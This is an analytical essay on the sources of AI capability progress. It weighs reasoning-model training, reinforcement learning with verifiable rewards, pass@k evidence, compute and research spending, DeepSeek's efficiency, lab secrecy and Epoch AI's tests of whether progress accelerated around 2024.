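The gains from Toolformer, chain-of-thought prompting and the verifier don't appear to multiply. If they did, using all three with GPT-3 would be equivalent to increasing its training compute about 4,700 times (20 × 9 × 26). GPT-4 used only about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so GPT-3 with all three techniques should have been far better than GPT-4, but no one has found anything like that.

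Techniques that help with the same task often correct the same mistakes. If a calculator has already removed most arithmetic errors, a verifier has fewer left to catch. Davidson and colleagues suspected such diminishing returns but had little data to test the idea. AlphaCode provides some evidence. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, which raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques supplied nearly all of the improvement, and three others slightly lowered the score.

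Some of these gains grow with scale, as the Transformer's advantage does. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check

Developers of reasoning models build several of these ideas into training. They collect problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that reach the right answer or pass the tests, and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the successful solutions and less likely to write the failed ones, and the process repeats with the updated model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

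If reasoning at length, checking and backtracking lead to more right answers, the training makes them more common, without anyone having to write out or grade the reasoning. The model then reasons at length without a special prompt.

In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9x as much. Other pairs of models and two maths benchmarks gave gains between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models had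 probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other improvements made in the meantime. It also suggests that the gain may be larger than the gain from the Transformer, but this is doubtful for large training runs if Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right.

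The improvement was fairly broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Scores rose a lot in mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. However, benchmarks tend to use questions with clear answers, so they probably make the effect look broader than it is.

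Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from the training itself and part from the longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumed was the same model with reasoning training, and attributed about half the gain to each. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the same two models and concluded that most of the gain came from longer answers. The estimates differ mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off. Epoch AI counted the resulting improvement as an effect of training, while Ord compared the models at equal length and found a smaller effect. But the training also allowed the model to make good use of answers about 30 times longer, so the gain from longer answers depended on it too.

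### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the reasoning techniques of late 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less.

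Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a cheaper training run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments and good practice tasks, and both take longer with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at programming, and customers were waiting for GPT-5. OpenAI therefore seems to have done as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

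In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about 5x a year, but those runs did not always produce the best models. This is some of the best evidence that techniques mattered in this period, because leading models improved a great deal with relatively little more training compute.

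Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 counts only the final training run, so it does not show that progress became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6 once the company had learned to scale post-training.

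### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Capability extraction implies that the ability was already in the pre-trained (base) model. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should do better at pass@1, but the base model should catch up as k grows.

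Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Given enough attempts, the base models overtook the trained ones. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. Distillation, by contrast, gave small models new ways of reasoning, which came from the larger model.

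A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess right, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, training helped at every number of attempts. But guessing can't explain all of the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its successful solutions to 25 very hard problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

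Experiments from 2026 support Yue and colleagues on ordinary maths problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In short training runs, most of the improvement came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar test in which training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this result decisive, which is far too strong. The pass@64 scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the drop was a single problem.

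The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from models whose entire training the researchers controlled. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on longer ones that it had almost never solved. A solution counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses as the explanation.

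Zhang and colleagues think this explains the disagreement. Pre-training already covers standard maths and programming problems well, so reinforcement learning can add little there except reliability. It adds more when the practice problems are slightly beyond what the model can usually do. If the problems are much too hard, every attempt earns a reward of 0, so the algorithm has no successful solution to make more likely.

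In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) makes a similar argument about combining skills. Earlier researchers taught models two functions, f and g, then showed that reinforcement learning could teach them the unseen combination f(g(x)). But in Qu's experiments with three small language models, some models could carry out every step reliably and still did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A few worked examples of the combination were enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

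*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same issue by ordering the practice problems and adding guidance from a teacher. This extends what the model can solve, but some of the new ability may come from the teacher, as in distillation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that have not finished pre-training. This can also extend what they can solve, but reliably only if the model is large enough and has seen suitable data.

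Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, disagree with Yue and colleagues about tasks that use tools. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions that need two searches, where the second search depends on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, but could no longer solve one that the base model could. This is weak evidence, because six changes would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time if training had no effect. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, three problems became solvable and three stopped being so. The difference from a model trained to imitate expert solutions is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't and failed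 only one that the imitator solved.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and sometimes combines them into new ones. But the models are small (100 million to 32 billion parameters in most of the studies), and it isn't clear that the results hold for frontier models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose writing a program takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will get the whole program right about once in 200 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Someone who wants the program written would reasonably say the model has gained an ability, even if it has learned no new step.

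If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model learned in pre-training, then money spent on pre-training also makes post-training more productive, because a developer with a better base model can get more out of the same techniques.

### Why scaling these techniques becomes expensive

Several of the early techniques cost almost nothing to develop but made each answer 10 to 200 times as expensive. Reasoning models have the same drawback, because a developer pays for their long answers every time someone uses the model, not just once as with training. Ord points out that developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so an answer that takes 30 times as much compute is a serious cost.

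More reinforcement learning could reduce the need for long answers, but Ord thinks it gives poor returns. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a difficult school maths competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

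OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. The returns are poor partly because the model has to write a whole solution to learn whether the answer was right, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token.

Getting these returns still took little extra compute at first, because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training. The table shows how much compute a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes as that part grows, with pre-training compute set to 1.

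| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |

Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same benefit as answers three times as long. That benefit is an excellent deal if it adds 9% to the cost of training, but it may not be if it multiplies the cost by 5.5, as it would once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. A chart that xAI showed when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was already at about that point. In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

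Ord also estimated how much inference or reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the improvement between successive GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Earlier research suggests that this would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which roughly agrees with the AlphaCode result. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so its compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

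Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its early pace. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one or two years.

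But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how bad the returns are. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on graphs with little information about compute, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it cost so little. Better methods can also make the line steeper. In one published experiment, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

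Epoch AI also thinks inference costs are less of a lasting burden than Ord suggests. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly 5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls 5x to 10x a year, although benchmarks may exaggerate the fall because distilled models do unusually well on them. Falling costs help people who want last year's capability, but a developer who wants the best model still has to pay the high initial price.

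So far, the results of 2026 show no sign of the slowdown one might expect from Ord's analysis. In September, the trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index was still about 14 points a year. This doesn't prove him wrong, since he allowed for some further gains, and developers may have used better methods, larger base models or more inference compute. Companies tend to keep their training curves confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

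## Whether money also buys the better methods

If extra money makes better methods arrive sooner, public attention could have caused part of the technical progress too. This depends on how much research spending speeds up invention. Economists have studied that question in many industries, but they have only crude measurements for AI.

### The research production function

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply it to AI software. In a simplified form:

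growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is training efficiency, R is research input, and δ only sets the units. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can divide the work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

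Efficiency can therefore grow at a steady rate only if research input keeps growing. On a logarithmic scale, that steady rate is the growth rate of research input multiplied by λ/β, the return to research. If λ and β are both 1 and research input grows 2.4x a year, efficiency also grows 2.4x a year. If research input then stops growing, efficiency grows 1.88x in the next year, 1.47x in the year after and 1.32x in the third. Money can therefore matter a great deal even if it only keeps progress from slowing.

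A funding boom takes time to have its full effect. If research input growth rises from 1.5x to 2.4x a year in the same example, efficiency progress is still only about 2.1x a year after two years. We shouldn't expect the money that arrived in 2023 to cause a sudden jump in methods.

### Staff and experiments

Leading laboratories have hired very quickly. Tadepalli cites Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), who used Epoch AI data to estimate that laboratory staff have grown about 140% a year (2.4x) since ChatGPT's release. Ho and Whitfill estimate about 2.3x a year for OpenAI. But research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23% a year. Many of the laboratories' new employees presumably came from other companies and universities, or do work such as sales. A researcher who moves from a university to OpenAI gets far more computing power, but the field has no more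 researchers than before. The figures also start with ChatGPT's release, so they don't show whether hiring sped up after it.

Laboratories spend even more on experiments. According to press reports, OpenAI showed investors figures for 2024 that included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and all research and development compute to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The other $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending, went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These amounts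 are approximate because the investor figures included projections for the last months of 2024.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

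Experiments use so much compute because small tests can mislead. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also miss methods that work. RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and developers needed larger models to find out that they worked.

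To combine staff and compute into one growth rate, Tadepalli uses figures from Ho and Whitfill on a natural-log scale. Compute spending at OpenAI grew by 1.3 a year (3.7x) and staff by 0.85 (2.3x). Compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, so:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Research input therefore grew about 3.2x a year. The weights depend on the assumption that laboratories spend their money sensibly. If another dollar of compute produced more research than another dollar of salary, a laboratory would move money to compute until the two were equally useful. Each input's effect on research then matches its share of the budget. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as an upper limit, because the paper's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out experiments. The paper's central figure, 0.86, is based on staff alone.

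Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input gives the return to research. The result depends enormously on which estimates go into the division:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Research staff across the sector (1.23x) | Staff at leading laboratories (2.4x) | Staff and compute (3.2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09x (gains that don't depend on scale) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.5x (Tadepalli's average of four estimates) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
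| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

A return of 2 means efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles. None of these numbers is evidence that research spending caused the progress, because the division attributes all the progress to spending. If part of the measured gain came from running old, scale-dependent methods on more compute, the true return is lower.

### Whether efficiency progress sped up

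If money buys better methods, efficiency should have improved faster as research input grew faster. Estimates from recent models are higher than the older estimate of about 3x a year, but partly because they measure different things. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate, so they assumed constant progress, but they noted that progress might have accelerated with reasoning models.

Measuring the change requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models from before and after it. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. Even less information is available about post-training, the source of many recent gains. A rise from 3x to 6x a year would be huge, but both figures fall within the updated error range of 1.5x to 64x for the older estimate.

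Even better data might not show whether money buys better methods. If ideas are getting harder to find, research spending can have to grow rapidly just to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate, so a steady rate wouldn't show that the extra money was useless. If progress sped up, the cause could be the money, or one very good idea that researchers would have found anyway.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

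Most of the research budget goes to compute, so it matters whether skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Compute and staff can replace each other fairly easily if σ is above 1, and are needed in fixed proportions if it is 0.

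Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how far the companies had shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages. This gave σ = 2.58, which implies easy substitution. They then assumed that researchers need to run some experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, however large those models become. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

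The results differ because a unit of compute has become cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7x a year, and each dollar bought roughly 1.3x as much compute as the year before, so the total compute it bought grew about 4.8x a year. The compute used in frontier training runs grew 4x to 5x a year. A company could therefore spend much more and still afford hardly any more full-size experiments.

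Suppose compute takes two-thirds of a laboratory's research budget and its chip supply falls to a quarter of its previous level. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is 2.58, the laboratory can maintain its pace of research with about 3.5 times as many staff. If σ is 1, it needs 16 times as many. If σ is 0, no number of extra researchers will help. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an intermediate case, with σ at about 0.83, where unlimited research labour and the same compute would make software progress about 30 times faster. Adding researchers can therefore speed up progress a lot even when they substitute poorly for compute.

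The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. They based this on how OpenAI divides its costs, but most of what OpenAI calls training apparently went to experiments too. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites.

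An experiment would be more convincing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they invent. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known case of a laboratory that did well with limited compute. Its DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the best openly available pre-trained model at the time and used about a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1.

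Epoch AI credits three techniques for V3's efficiency:

- Multi-head latent attention saves memory. A language model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to it. DeepSeek's model stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs.
- DeepSeek improved the mixture-of-experts design. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek found a better way to spread the work evenly among the parts of the network.
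- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict a further token as well as the next one, so it learns more from the same text.

The dispute over DeepSeek's costs is mostly about what to count. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Both figures could be right, since one covers a few weeks' use of some chips and the other covers buying all of them. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full research bill would be roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough, but it is a fairer comparison with what other laboratories spend on developing a model.

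DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China because of US export rules. A shortage of good chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. Plentiful chips may weaken that reason. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Money may therefore change which methods people look for as well as how many they find.

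DeepSeek is weaker evidence that a laboratory can lead the field without much compute. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning training worked, so DeepSeek did not have to pay to find that out. It may also have learned from other companies' models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had all collected exchanges with Claude for distillation, with MiniMax collecting the most, at over 13 million. DeepSeek also had money because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out. The methods needed money, but some of it came from trading profits rather than from investors excited by a chatbot.

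### Secrecy

Commercial success can also slow the spread of methods. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022, so any laboratory could use them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left details of the model's size, training compute and data out of the technical report, citing the "competitive landscape" and safety. That year the *Washington Post* reported that Google would hold back AI papers until it had turned the work into products.

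If laboratories keep their results secret, they repeat each other's experiments, including the failed ones. This lowers λ in the research production function, so each extra researcher adds less, which could cancel part of the gain from the new money. But a company has more reason to pay for an expensive discovery if its rivals can't copy it the next month.

Secrets in this field don't seem to last long. Denain and Wu list several ways ideas get out, including rumours, reverse engineering and training on a rival's outputs. Sometimes competitors only need to learn that something is possible. OpenAI introduced o1-preview without explaining how it worked, and about four months later DeepSeek published its method for R1. Secrecy probably wastes a good deal of money, but nobody has measured how much it slows the field.

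### AI systems as researchers

Since 2025, laboratories have had another research input to buy, which is AI itself. Better models help researchers find better methods, and those methods lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up on its own, with no growth in staff or compute. In their model this happens if:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

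They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research input both grow about 3x a year. They set the last factor at 6.5, so a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research output by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop is therefore "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

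This calculation is very rough, and its errors could go either way. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people's own impressions. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the 15% threshold depends on efficiency growing only 3x a year. If it grows 10x, as Ho guesses, and research input still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% effect would be enough. Tadepalli uses a different model, which leaves out experiments, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty in that result than all the other inputs together.

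A feedback loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive, the effect would equal about a year and a half of growing the staff 2.4x a year. METR tentatively found that AI explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but the loop could still fade if the company stopped adding chips and people.

The laboratories' own measurements show that they use AI much more than before. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are weaker evidence of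 how much faster methods improve, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a 100-fold rise may start from almost nothing.

People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor guide too. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took longer on the tasks that allowed AI, although they believed it had saved them time. Newer models may well give a different result, but the trial is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

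Timing is also the main reason AI research assistants can't explain a change that began in 2024. That year's models came from research done in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were widely used and at least a year before there was clear evidence that AI made such work faster. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025. They consider this assumption safe for 2023 and earlier and borderline for 2024, and they get similar results when they leave 2024 out. AI may still have helped keep progress fast in 2025 and 2026.

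## The faster progress since 2024 and what its timing shows

Money should take a year or two to produce better models, while a new training method should improve them as soon as developers release models that use it. The date when progress sped up is therefore evidence about the cause. Epoch AI looked for that date using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the record score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward, nearly twice as fast.

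### Whether progress sped up

Epoch kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted a line with one bend to their scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that gave the smallest squared error. It compared the bent line with a straight one on two criteria that penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the bent line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, the bent line did better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other.

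It is therefore likely that progress sped up, but how much and when are quite uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.3x to 3.1x for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for its date.

The record-holders in Epoch's data also show that the older trend was far from steady:

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | Gopher, 104.0 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 17 |
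| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.6 | 1 |
| February to December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.6 | o1, 142.3 | 20 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1, 142.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 13 |

The rate of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 is an average over a rapid rise up to GPT-4 and almost a year in which hardly any model beat it. Progress since April 2024 has been much faster than in that slow year, but 2025 was no faster than the 15 months before GPT-4. The early scores are poor evidence, since the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023, and says its conclusions don't change substantially without them. Still, the index is better evidence of a recovery from a slow year than of a break in a long steady trend.

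METR's time horizon data go back further, and Epoch found a similar change in them, a 40% acceleration dated to October 2024. In the values Epoch used, the horizon doubled about every 6.5 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, every 8.5 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and every 4.3 months from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On this measure, recent progress has been faster than in either earlier period.

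The scale may distort part of this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

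The best models passed through the easy range between GPT-4 (about 5 minutes) and o1 (39 minutes, in December 2024), so some of the rise during 2024 may have required little improvement. But the easy range can't explain why the horizon kept doubling about every four months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, which reached nearly 5 hours.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, used a stricter test. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI checked which curves best predicted the capabilities of AI models left out of the fitting.

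It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices of its own. One combined individual questions from several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition. The other came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The eight candidate curves were:

- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
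- a line that could have one bend
- five curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early models only and measured how well it predicted the later ones. It then added the next model to the early group and repeated this. The first group ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period Epoch had chosen in advance.

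A burst of new releases can look like faster progress even if the best score rises no faster. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that drew straight lines between records and compared the curves day by day. The main conclusions held in all four.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. On each metric, though, some of the steepening curves did almost as well. If one of those is right, progress has been speeding up gradually and there may be no particular date to explain.

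On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits, which would fit the technique explanation well. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

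Epoch also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three accelerating metrics concentrate on mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately worked on.

The success of the two-line model doesn't prove that reasoning training caused the acceleration, because the two groups of models also come from different periods. In a later analysis, Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. Anything else that changed around the end of 2024, such as the increase in inference compute, would produce nearly the same split.

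### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI found a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The reasoning-model trend starts with o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. The bend that Epoch had found earlier came five months before that release, and the 90% interval for its date ended 24 days before the release. At first sight, this rules out reasoning models as the start of the acceleration.

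However, the fit that gave the April date required the two parts of the line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, as the study of April 2026 found, a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores. Epoch's September 2026 trends show how large this effect could be. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning trend was already almost 5 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. So this method might find a bend in early 2024 even if nothing had changed before September 2024.

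One data point may also have made the faster trend appear to begin too early. The earlier data list Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132.3, a record at the time. In the later data, which separate two versions of the model, the May version scored 127.2 and the September version scored 132.7. The first analysis may therefore have dated the better version four months early.

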